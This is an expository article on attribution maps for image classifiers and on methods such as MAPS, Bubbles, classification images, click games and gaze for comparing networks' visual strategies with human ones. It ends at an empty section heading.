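# Testing Which Network Explanations Match Human Visual Strategies Without Human Attribution Maps

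## What an attribution map is, and why people do not come with one

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for its contribution to a neural network's decision about that image. A heat map of these scores over a photograph of a dog might show high values on the ears and muzzle and low ones on the lawn. Engineers use attribution maps to find networks that reach correct answers from the wrong evidence. Vision scientists can also use them to assess networks as models of human vision. Some networks are candidates because they recognise objects about as accurately as people do and fail on many of the same images, but a good model should also use the same evidence as people. An observer's visual strategy is the image information the observer uses to reach a decision and how the observer weights it.

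Comparing a network's attribution map directly with a person's would require computing both, but most procedures for computing a map need access that a human brain does not offer. *MAPS* (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies; Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes hiding all but the pixels a map ranks highest and comparing how people and networks perform on what is left. How useful this is depends on what the maps are and how much they differ, so the methods for computing them come first.

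### From class score to map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An attribution method computes an attribution map from a network and an image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the simplest possible classifier, a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. There the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of the approximation are the derivatives of the score:

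$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Gradient saliency gives each pixel the largest magnitude of $w$ among its three colour channels. Software computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. The method is still in everyday use. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) includes it among the standard baselines for image classifiers, but with a sum over the colour channels instead of the maximum that Simonyan and colleagues used.

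Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate between images no person could tell apart. They moved along a very short line in image space, on which the network's answer stayed correct throughout, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, smoothed-gradient saliency, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

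$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no ground truth for what a map should look like. In the MAPS work, the method is called Noise Tunnel Saliency.

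Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. For a weighted sum, this is exactly the pixel's share of the total. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if black is coded as 0, the map omits a black ball on a white background even when the network correctly finds it.

All of these depend on the slope at or near the image itself, and a slope can vanish where the evidence has already done its work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so gradient saliency and input times gradient both assign $x$ nothing, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Their own method, integrated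 gradients, adds up slopes along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score for $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. However, the black ball's pixels still score 0 with a black baseline, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 for every black pixel.

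Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass itself. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which let a positive input through and turn a negative one into 0. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the way forward. Deconvolution, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), ignores the forward input and passes back whatever signal arrives from above, provided that signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation as a variant of it, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the result as a combination of the two rules: the signal survives only if both conditions hold. Take a signal of +2 or −2 arriving at a single unit:

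| Forward input to the unit | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over dozens of layers and millions of units these small differences add up to maps that look quite unlike one another.

Occlusion, which also goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, uses no derivatives. It covers a patch $P$ of the image with grey, runs the network again and records the drop in the score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$. Sliding the patch across the image fills in the map. Ablation extends the idea from patches to any chosen set of features. Muzellec and colleagues describe their version as disabling the network's internal feature channels, which requires access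 to the network's internals, unlike covering a patch.

### What a person lacks

Gradient saliency needs a class score to differentiate and parameters to send the derivative back through, and an experiment on a person provides neither. In the task that Muzellec and colleagues used, people see an image for a tenth of a second and then pick one of two objects, so each trial yields only one correct or incorrect choice. They argue that brain imaging does not solve this problem, because it provides only indirect correlates of population activity and cannot isolate what each visual feature contributed to a decision.

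An experimenter can estimate a network's derivatives without access to its internals, though slowly, by changing one pixel slightly, running the network again, and dividing the change in score by the size of the change in the pixel. With a person, the experimenter would have to measure the change in the proportion of correct answers, which a single pixel out of the 50,176 in a 224 by 224 image will barely affect. Suppose the altered pixel raises accuracy from 0.800 to 0.801. Just to get the standard error of the difference down to 0.001 for that one pixel, the experimenter would need about 320,000 trials with the change and as many without it.

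Deconvolution and guided backpropagation pose a different problem because they are defined by rules for handling ReLUs, which brains do not have. It is unclear what a human Deconvolution map would represent. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients are defined for any differentiable function, so one can at least imagine the human maps they would give.

Occlusion is the exception because it needs only outputs, which people can provide. An experimenter can cover a patch of a photograph, show it to people and count their errors. The obstacle is the number of trials. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into a 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Muzellec and colleagues collected at least 36 responses for each masked image they tested. At that rate, a single occlusion map would take 196 × 36 = 7,056 trials, and maps for the 40 photographs in their human experiments would take 282,240.

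Even then the map would be rough. At an accuracy of 0.9, a proportion based on 36 responses has a standard error of 0.05, or five percentage points. Each patch covers only about half a percent of the image, so hiding one will seldom lower people's accuracy by nearly that much. Halving the standard error would take four times as many trials. The money would also pay for only one version of the map, made with one patch size. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which the highlighted area shifted across the image as the size of the grey square changed.

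Showing the same photograph repeatedly causes a problem with people that does not arise with networks. A network with fixed weights responds to the 196th version of a photograph exactly as it would if that version came first. A person who has seen the dog with its tail covered already knows that the picture contains a dog, and roughly where. Muzellec and colleagues guarded against this with a rule that each subject sees each image only once. Applied to occlusion, the rule would require 7,056 different people per photograph, though each could also do one trial on every other photograph. Muzellec and colleagues had 56 participants in their experiment with masked images. Even at that scale, the rule seems to have been hard to keep. In another of their conditions, 14 participants supplied at least 36 responses per image, which is impossible if nobody saw an image twice.

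Psychophysicists have easier ways to find out which parts of an image people use. The Bubbles technique, for example, shows people an image through randomly placed holes. Such methods produce a kind of human importance map, but not by the procedure used to compute a network's map.

### How much the choice of method matters

Different attribution methods can give very different maps for the same network and image. *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Al-Ghetaa, 2024), the master's thesis that preceded MAPS, illustrates this by applying five methods to one network and one photograph of a person. The five maps are plainly different. If all methods gave roughly the same map, one could take any network that behaves like a person, compute its map by any method and offer the result as a hypothesis about people.

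To measure how much attribution methods disagree, Muzellec and colleagues rescaled every map for each of 200 test images to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computed the distance between pairs of maps. Some pairs came from different methods applied to the same network, and others came from the same method applied to what they call different initializations of the network. The distances between methods were far larger (p < 0.001). They report the test statistic as Z = 0, which is presumably the rank sum of the Wilcoxon test, since a z-score of 0 would mean no difference. A rank sum of 0 would mean that the methods differed more than the initializations did on every image.

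For two maps of $N$ entries rescaled in this way, the squared distance equals $2N(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between them, so a large distance means a low correlation. A map whose positive and negative scores balance symmetrically has no correlation with its own absolute value. Some methods keep signs and others discard them, and Muzellec and colleagues mention no step that corrects for this before the comparison. Part of the gap between methods may therefore come from how they handle signs.

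The other side of the comparison deserves more suspicion, because Muzellec and colleagues seem to have re-initialized only the last layer. They took publicly available weights, already trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, froze every layer except the last, and fitted that layer to 1,400 images in five passes. They never state what they re-initialized, although "initialization" suggests networks trained from scratch from different random starting points, and at one point they write of independently trained networks.

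If so, the copies had little room to differ. The score is $S_c(x) = v_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the frozen layers and $v_c$ is the retrained weights. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then $J_h(x)^{\top} v_c$, where $J_h(x)$, the combined derivative of all the frozen layers, is identical in every copy. Fitting $v_c$ is also a convex problem, so different starting points cannot lead to separate local minima, although 220 small steps (five passes in batches of 32) may well stop short of the minimum. On this reading, the finding is that maps vary more with the method than with a refit of the last layer, which is believable and not very surprising. The experiment would not show whether the method also matters more than full retraining.

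Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recounts a large comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies networks that detect malaria in blood smears, allows a rough comparison between changing the method and changing the network. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which build coarse maps from a network's late layers, gave similar results for two quite different architectures, with the scores concentrated near the parasite. On one of those networks, ResNet-18, integrated gradients and SHAP (a method based on game theory) scattered high scores across the whole image. In this case, changing the method changed the map more than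 changing the network did. But maps can also vary with the network. *Position* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays where maps reproduced poorly from one architecture to another, and argues that the stability of an explanation belongs to the pair of network and method, never to the network alone.

Some attribution methods may be faulty, but even correct ones can disagree because they compute different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of this rise to $x_1$, which is the smaller input everywhere along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. Whichever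 input comes second produces the entire rise, so each gets one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them "seems somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that every method contains a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the image with, or which changes to the image count as small.

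Examining the network's internals also doesn't settle which map is right. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built small logical tasks for which they could work out which inputs contain the information needed for the answer. Every method they analysed missed needed information in at least some scenarios, and many gave scores above zero to inputs that had no effect on the output. There is no comparable ground truth for photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, recommends attribution methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but considers them insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

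### The question, and two words for it

Muzellec and colleagues worked with 11 network architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent vision transformers, and 12 attribution methods. Nine of the methods are basic: those defined above except smoothed-gradient saliency, plus GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that draws its baselines at random, and feature permutation, which shuffles features instead of removing them as ablation does. The other three, including smoothed-gradient saliency, average a basic method over noisy copies of the image. Each of the 132 pairs of network and method yields a map for any photograph, and each map is a candidate explanation of which pixels people use and in what order of importance. Varying the noise levels, baselines and patch sizes would multiply the number of candidates, and there is no human map to rank them by.

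A candidate can also fail because the network relies on different evidence from people, or because the method misrepresents what the network relies on. Tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a map shows what the network used, address only the second failure. They don't measure human-likeness, which is how closely the map matches what people use, so a perfectly faithful map would pass all of them even if the network relied on very different evidence from people.

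Papers on this question do not use the terms "Target" and "Reference" consistently. *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024), a conference abstract that introduced the approach, calls the network that supplies the maps the "Target" and the human, or the network standing in for one, the "Reference". A second abstract from the same year, *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, uses the terms the same way, with ResNet-50 as Target and AlexNet as Reference. The 2025 paper swaps them, so that the Reference is the system that can be fully accessed and the Target is the one whose behaviour alone is visible, and a reader who misses the change will get every comparison backwards.

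Here, an open system is an observer whose attribution maps can be computed because its internals are accessible, which in practice means a network. A closed system is an observer for which only behaviour is available. People are closed systems, as are the monkeys that Muzellec and colleagues tested. An experimenter can also treat a network as a closed system by ignoring its internals. This is useful because the network's attribution maps can still be used to check an answer reached without them.

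## Substitutes for a human attribution map: Bubbles, clicks and gaze

Psychologists were estimating which parts of an image people use long before anyone computed an attribution map for a modern network. Some of their methods hide parts of the image and measure the effect on accuracy. Others ask people to point out what matters, or record where they look. Each method produces one number per pixel, so the result can be correlated with a network's map, but the meaning of that correlation depends on how each map was made.

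### Looking through random holes

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced the best known of these methods. On each trial, the experimenter covers a picture with an opaque sheet, cuts holes in it at random places and asks a person to categorise what shows through. If people tend to answer correctly when a hole falls on the eyes and incorrectly when none does, they are using the eyes.

Muzellec and colleagues ran a version of this on 40 photographs as a benchmark for their own procedure. Their holes have soft edges. Hole $k$, centred at $c_k$, lets through a fraction $b_k(x) = \exp(-\lVert x - c_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ of pixel $x$, with $\sigma$ = 20 pixels, so it is fully transparent at its centre and fades outwards. Each mask has 20 holes, and a union rule combines them into the visibility of each pixel:

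$$v(x) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{20} \big(1 - b_k(x)\big)$$

If two holes each let half of a pixel through, the pixel's visibility is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Overlapping holes therefore reveal more of a pixel than either hole alone, but never more than the whole pixel. The person sees a blend of the photograph, with weight $v(x)$, and a uniform grey, with weight $1 - v(x)$.

Twenty such holes would leave the average pixel a little over half visible in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but only about one seventh visible in one of 640 by 480, a common size in the source collection. Muzellec and colleagues write that they kept the images at native resolution, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

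They made 50 masks for each photograph and collected 18 responses to each mask. The composite map is a weighted sum of the masks,

$$M(x) \propto \sum_{t=1}^{50} w_t\, v_t(x),$$

where the weight $w_t$ is large if people did better than average with mask $t$ and close to zero if they did worse. Muzellec and colleagues then blurred the sum and passed it through a logistic curve to suppress noise and sharpen the regions that remained. To test the maps, they kept only the top 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50 percent of pixels, replaced the rest with grey and showed the results to people in seven new experiments.

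Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used a simpler formula. They added up the masks from all correct trials and divided this sum, pixel by pixel, by the sum of all masks. Where a pixel's visibility doesn't affect accuracy, this ratio equals the overall accuracy, which they held at 75 percent by adding or removing holes. Regions with a ratio significantly above 0.75 help people answer correctly.

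In their experiment, 45 students saw the same ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group named the person, another judged the gender and another judged whether the face was expressive. The holes revealed different levels of detail, from coarse shading to fine lines. People needed an average of 33 holes to reach 75 percent accuracy for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. At the finest level of detail, they relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to name the person, on the eye at the left of the picture to judge gender and on the mouth to judge expression. Since all three groups saw the same pictures, a map of the conspicuous parts of a face could not account for all three results.

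Bonnar and colleagues also put a computer program through the same procedure. It compared each fragment with the same fragment of every stored picture and chose the best match, which makes it a measure of where the images objectively differ. Its maps agreed only partly with the human ones. Since both maps came from the same formula, the disagreement is evidence about the observers. (The match in procedure was not perfect. For the program, the researchers fixed the number of holes and adjusted the difficulty with added noise.)

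### What the holes cost

Muzellec and colleagues applied 50 masks to each of 40 photographs and collected 18 responses per masked image, for a total of 36,000 trials. They needed another 9,960 trials to test the resulting maps. (At one point they put the number of bubbled images at about 10,000, but 40 times 50 is 2,000.) Building a map took 900 trials per photograph, about an eighth of what an occlusion map would take. Bubbles needs fewer trials because each one gives some information about every place where a hole fell.

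They could probably have got better maps for the same money by showing 900 different masks once each instead of 50 masks 18 times each. At an accuracy of 0.8, 18 responses estimate the accuracy for one mask with a standard error of nine percentage points. More responses per mask would shrink that error, but not the error that comes from where the holes in only 50 masks happened to fall. Using 900 masks would have averaged out both. The Bubbles maps in this work are therefore a somewhat weak version of the method, and another method that beats them might not beat a stronger version.

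Bubbles images preserved which photographs people find hard or easy better than hand-made cut-outs did. Muzellec and colleagues made the cut-outs by isolating each object and replacing everything else with grey. People's accuracy was 0.93 on the cut-outs, compared with 0.83 on the Bubbles images that kept what appears to be 20 percent of the pixels. (The paper says 80 percent, but the surrounding text makes sense only if that is the share hidden.) However, consistency, meaning the correlation across photographs between accuracy on the altered images and accuracy on the intact ones, was 0.56 for the Bubbles images and only 0.38 for the cut-outs. Part of this gap may arise because accuracies that all lie near 1 leave little variation to correlate.

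### Adding noise instead of holes

Bubbles is a variant of an older technique, the classification image, which leaves the whole stimulus visible and adds faint random noise to it. *Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004) describes the standard case, in which the observer sees one of two signals, $I_X$ or $I_Y$, in Gaussian white noise on each trial and reports which one it was. The noise sometimes makes one signal look more like the other, and the observer's answers reveal which of these chance resemblances had an effect.

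The estimator sorts the noise fields by signal and response. Write $\bar N_{XY}$ for the average noise on trials where the signal was X and the observer answered Y, and similarly for the other combinations. The classification image is

$$C = (\bar N_{XX} + \bar N_{YX}) - (\bar N_{XY} + \bar N_{YY}),$$

the average noise behind "X" answers minus the average noise behind "Y" answers.

For one class of observer, this recovers the strategy exactly. A linear observer multiplies the stimulus by a template $T$, which gives each pixel a weight, adds up the products, adds some internal noise and answers "X" if the total reaches a criterion. The noise $N$ in the stimulus can influence such an observer only through the weighted sum $N \cdot T$. On trials with the answer "X", this sum is higher than usual, while in every direction at right angles to $T$ the noise still averages zero. Averaging therefore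 leaves something proportional to the template:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = kT$$

The classification image is the closest thing psychophysics has to a gradient, which for a weighted sum is also $T$. Computing it takes a great many answers but no access to the brain.

The technique needs so many answers that it has mostly been limited to simple stimuli. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) note in *Clicktionary* that methods of this family typically take thousands of trials per person, even for faces and synthetic objects that vary little in shape. Dogs in photographs vary in pose, position and lighting, so no single template fits them all. One could add noise to a single photograph and estimate a local template for it, but the next photograph would require just as many trials.

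### Do the holes change what people do?

Murray and Gold had two objections to Bubbles, one mathematical and one experimental. They proved that for an unbiased linear observer the expected Bubbles image is

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = u + v \cdot b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are constants, $b$ is the shape of one hole, $*$ means blurring one image with another and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The template is multiplied by the difference between the two signals, so the map is blank wherever the signals are identical, even if the observer relies on that place. The result is also blurred twice. With a hole of $\sigma$ = 20 pixels, the two blurs equal one blur with $\sigma$ of about 28 pixels, so the 2025 settings could not resolve anything as small as a dog's eye in most photographs. A researcher can compute the Bubbles image from the classification image, but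 not the reverse.

The experimental objection is more serious. A person who sees only fragments of a picture may use parts that they would ignore if it were intact. Murray and Gold tested this with four clipped discs placed at the corners of a square. People see a square with illusory edges when the discs face inwards, but not when they all face the same way. In both versions, the discs are rotated slightly to make the pattern "fat" or "thin", and the observer has to say which it is.

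Earlier classification images had shown that people judge the version without a square from a single disc, both for three observers in the original work and for five more in a replication. When Murray and Gold had three students do the task through an average of 30 holes, all three used two or three discs in this version. In the version with illusory edges, people normally use one or two whole sides of the square, including the empty stretch between the discs, but one of the three students used a single disc. The Bubbles maps could not have shown use of the empty stretch, because a hole over a blank area reveals nothing.

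Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem in 2001. They showed people only the regions of faces that Bubbles had identified and found that accuracy was about as high as with whole faces. Murray and Gold did not accept this as proof. The reduced faces had the same total contrast as the whole ones, concentrated in a smaller area, which made the useful regions easier to see. Also, if a face has several redundant cues and people normally use one or two, the holes would force them to use different cues on different trials. The map would then include all of these cues, and the reduced face would still support normal accuracy because it shows the usual ones.

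Gosselin and Schyns replied in the same issue that the linear observer is too simple a model to be the basis for deciding how to study categorisation. They also proposed that holes one pixel wide would remove the blur, and that dividing by the difference between the signals would then recover the template. In two new experiments with faces, they found that people used roughly similar strategies with holes and with noise, and that the contrast people needed fell in proportion as the number of holes rose. They added that objects in ordinary life are often partly hidden.

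Murray and Gold (2004) maintained their objections in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. Dividing by the difference image is impossible where the difference is zero and greatly magnifies the noise where it is small. People demonstrably use such places, including irrelevant landmarks in alignment tasks and illusory contours. The contrast experiment used 400 to 700 very small holes, whereas published Bubbles studies had used about 25 larger ones. On natural occlusion, they doubted that anyone normally recognises faces through 25 small holes. Their main point was that finding one task in which the holes leave strategies unchanged does not refute evidence that they change strategies in another, and Gosselin and Schyns had not explained what was wrong with the disc experiment.

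Gosselin and Schyns have the stronger argument about the model. Recognising a dog in an arbitrary pose takes more than a weighted sum of pixels, so the formula for $\mathbb{E}[B]$ does not describe the maps that Muzellec and colleagues built. But the objection about redundant cues still applies to those maps, because it does not depend on the observer being linear and photographs of animals contain many redundant cues.

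A map of single pixels can show very little about how an observer combines parts of an image. Suppose a photograph has two useful parts, a head and a tail, and a mask reveals each independently with probability 1/4. One observer needs both parts, and is correct 90 percent of the time with both and 50 percent otherwise. Seeing the head raises this observer's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. A second observer needs only one part, and is correct 90 percent of the time with either or both and 50 percent with neither. Seeing the head raises this observer's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent. For each observer, the tail has the same effect as the head. Experimenters usually rescale maps to a common range, which makes the two observers' maps identical even though their strategies are quite different.

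Murray and Gold also suggested a remedy they were then testing, which was to vary the contrast of every pixel slightly while leaving the whole picture visible. *The dual nature of the human face* (2014), a later Bubbles study of social judgments, includes a second experiment with most of the face visible, partly to check that the results did not depend on the holes.

### Asking people to point

Clicking doesn't need random masks. A person who already knows what the picture shows selects the parts that matter, so a few minutes of work can replace hundreds of trials. By comparison, a study cited by Linsley and colleagues needed about 14,000 participants to search ten images for the smallest patches from which people can still recognise an object.

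Their own solution was Clicktionary, a two-player game. One player, the teacher, saw a photograph and dragged the mouse over its most informative parts. The other, the student, started with a black screen on which these parts appeared as patches of 18 by 18 pixels, and typed guesses until one was right. Pairs competed for a place on a scoreboard by using as few patches as possible. If the student recognised the object after $j$ patches, the $i$-th patch got a score of $i/j$, so patches just before recognition counted most. Averaging the scores over pairs gave a map for each photograph.

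The maps were fairly reliable. When Linsley and colleagues split the players into random halves, the maps from the two halves correlated at 0.79 in an experiment with 46 participants and at 0.60 in one with 14 participants and harder images. But the scoring rule gave the highest scores to patches that appeared after the student had already recognised the object, unless the teacher stopped while the student was typing. After the first click, a new patch appeared every 50 to 300 milliseconds, or five to six per second on average, and a student needs about a second to type "dog". The maps also changed with skill, since pairs who needed few patches produced sparser maps.

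ClickMe, the successor, replaces the student with a network, VGG16, so that people can play alone. It produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, in which each pixel's value is the probability that a player clicked it. The switch to a network creates a new risk, because players who want to win have a reason to learn what VGG16 responds to.

In both games, the teacher has unlimited access to the photograph and reports which parts seem likely to help somebody else. People may have poor insight into what they use to recognize an object in a tenth of a second, and parts with names, such as a muzzle or a wheel, are easier to think of than a texture or the overall outline.

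### Eighty-four networks and a trade-off

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used these maps for the largest comparison of its time. They computed gradient saliency for 84 networks trained on ImageNet and correlated each network's maps with the ClickMe maps of the same images. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players, so a network whose maps matched the players' maps as closely as the two halves matched each other would score 100 percent.

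No network came close, and the best, DenseNet121, reached 38 percent. More accurate networks tended to match people better up to DenseNet121's level of accuracy, but beyond it they matched people less and less. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84, labelled 85.8 percent of ImageNet images correctly but had an alignment of 22 percent, the same as BagNet33, which labelled only 63 percent correctly. People marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the background. Fel and colleagues also used the average of all the ClickMe maps, essentially a blob in the middle, as a prediction for every image, and only half of the networks did better.

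A network with speckled gradients will correlate poorly with smooth human maps even if it uses the same regions. Fel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on maps shrunk by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine speckle. The trade-off remained, and it also appeared with the Clicktionary maps. But they compared all 84 networks through one attribution method, so a decline in how well gradient saliency describes newer architectures would look the same as a decline in the networks' resemblance to people. ConvNeXt illustrates this problem, since its answers matched people's best among the networks in the work of Muzellec and colleagues.

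To bring networks closer to people, Fel and colleagues added a penalty to training, which they call the neural harmonizer. Let $g$ be the network's gradient map for an image and $\phi$ the human map. The network learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The function $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several resolutions, so that coarse agreement counts even where clicks were imprecise. The function $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only values above the mean. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, and the last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$. A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7 to 72.6 percent alignment, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 percent.

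A higher score on the quantity in the penalty is no surprise, and a network might learn to produce human-looking gradients while deciding much as before. Fel and colleagues had an independent test. They took 100 photographs of animals and 100 of vehicles and revealed between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels, according to the Clicktionary maps. A flood-fill procedure started at the most important pixel and spread outwards, preferring neighbours with high scores, so that people saw one connected region and no scattered fragments. Scrambled texture filled the rest. Each of 199 participants saw only one version of each photograph, for 400 milliseconds, and had to decide between animal and non-animal within 550 milliseconds. (An appendix gives 650.)

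The networks did the same task on the same images. Fel and colleagues plotted each observer's accuracy, relative to its accuracy on intact images, against the share of pixels revealed. The more accurate networks again resembled people less. The harmonized transformer was an exception, although its training had not involved this task. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty changed how the network decides. However, the curves average over photographs, so a network could match the human curve while failing on entirely different photographs from those that people get wrong.

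In the same experiment, alignment with ClickMe maps correlated with alignment with Clicktionary maps at 0.77 across the ordinary networks. Alignment with ClickMe maps correlated with the match to human accuracy curves at 0.51. For Clicktionary maps, that correlation was only 0.21 and not significant, even though those maps had determined which pixels people and networks saw. A network whose map agrees with what people point to may still use those pixels differently when making decisions.

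Members of the same group have since reported a similar trade-off in how well networks predict brain activity. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* that as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in a monkey's object-recognition area. Harmonized networks did not show this decline. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* that progress on engineering benchmarks no longer produces better models of vision, and that such models will have to come from training designed for that purpose.

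### Where people look

People direct the fovea, the small part of the retina with sharp vision, at places they want to see in detail, and a camera can record those places without a game or introspection. But where people look can differ from what they use to decide. They can use what lies outside the fovea, fixate a point midway between two useful regions, or look at something striking that has no bearing on the decision. Gaze could not help at all in the task that Muzellec and colleagues set, because the photograph disappeared after a tenth of a second and people need roughly a fifth of a second to start an eye movement.

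Linsley and colleagues found almost no relation between where people pointed and where they were predicted to look. Their Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.03 with the fixations predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of human gaze, and at 0.00 with a map of visually conspicuous regions. The fixations were predicted rather than recorded, and they were for photographs viewed without a task. People might well look elsewhere when recognising an object.

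*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) addressed the question with far more data, from 79 experiments and 7,810 participants. Its six measures of which regions people select came from eye movements during free viewing and search, and from tasks in which people discriminated between images, located points or judged how recognisable a patch was. Attribution maps overlapped significantly with all six measures. Guided backpropagation in fairly simple networks best predicted what the human measures had in common.

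They also tested the correlations by intervention. In a speeded recognition task, people classified photographs masked according to the networks' maps more easily than photographs with control masks. Masks made from human data also affected the networks' performance. This is close to the idea behind MAPS, but it shows only that the selected regions are useful to people, and many different maps would select useful regions.

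### Ranking attribution methods against human regions

If human maps were a fixed standard, one could apply several attribution methods to the same network and see which comes closest to them. Linsley and colleagues did this with VGG16. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. It correlated with the Clicktionary maps at 0.33, and a sensitivity analysis at 0.03. The two methods did not correlate with each other on the images where Linsley and colleagues compared them.

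They concluded that people and networks use different features. That conclusion seems obvious with a score of 0.03 but much less so with 0.33, and VGG16 was the same for both scores. The higher score also doesn't show that relevance propagation describes VGG16 better, since a method that favoured the outlines of objects would also score well against human clicks.

The choice of method can reverse which of two networks looks more human-like. The harmonized transformer of Fel and colleagues is far more human-like than the ordinary one when measured by gradient saliency. They also computed attention rollout, which follows the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the output. The rollout maps correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.38 for the harmonized network and 0.393 for the ordinary one. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonizing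 changes how the network integrates information but not its attention. Another possibility is that rollout cannot detect the change, because it ignores everything in the network except attention weights.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ranked methods by how well people could classify photographs from the selected regions, instead of by overlap. In three experiments, people saw only segments cut from the photographs. The researchers chose the segments using people's eye movements, people's manual selections, or one of two attribution methods applied to a ResNet: Grad-CAM or XRAI, which scores whole regions. Grad-CAM's segments worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but poorly for objects, and XRAI's did the reverse. The ResNet largely showed the same pattern when given these segments, but on segments that people had chosen, the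 network's results differed from people's.

A ranking from one set of photographs may not carry over to another. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth regions, which probably suit a landscape whose evidence is spread out, while a tight segment suits a single object. A comparison of methods on photographs of dogs and cars may partly measure which method's typical region is the right size for those objects.

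### One strategy, several maps

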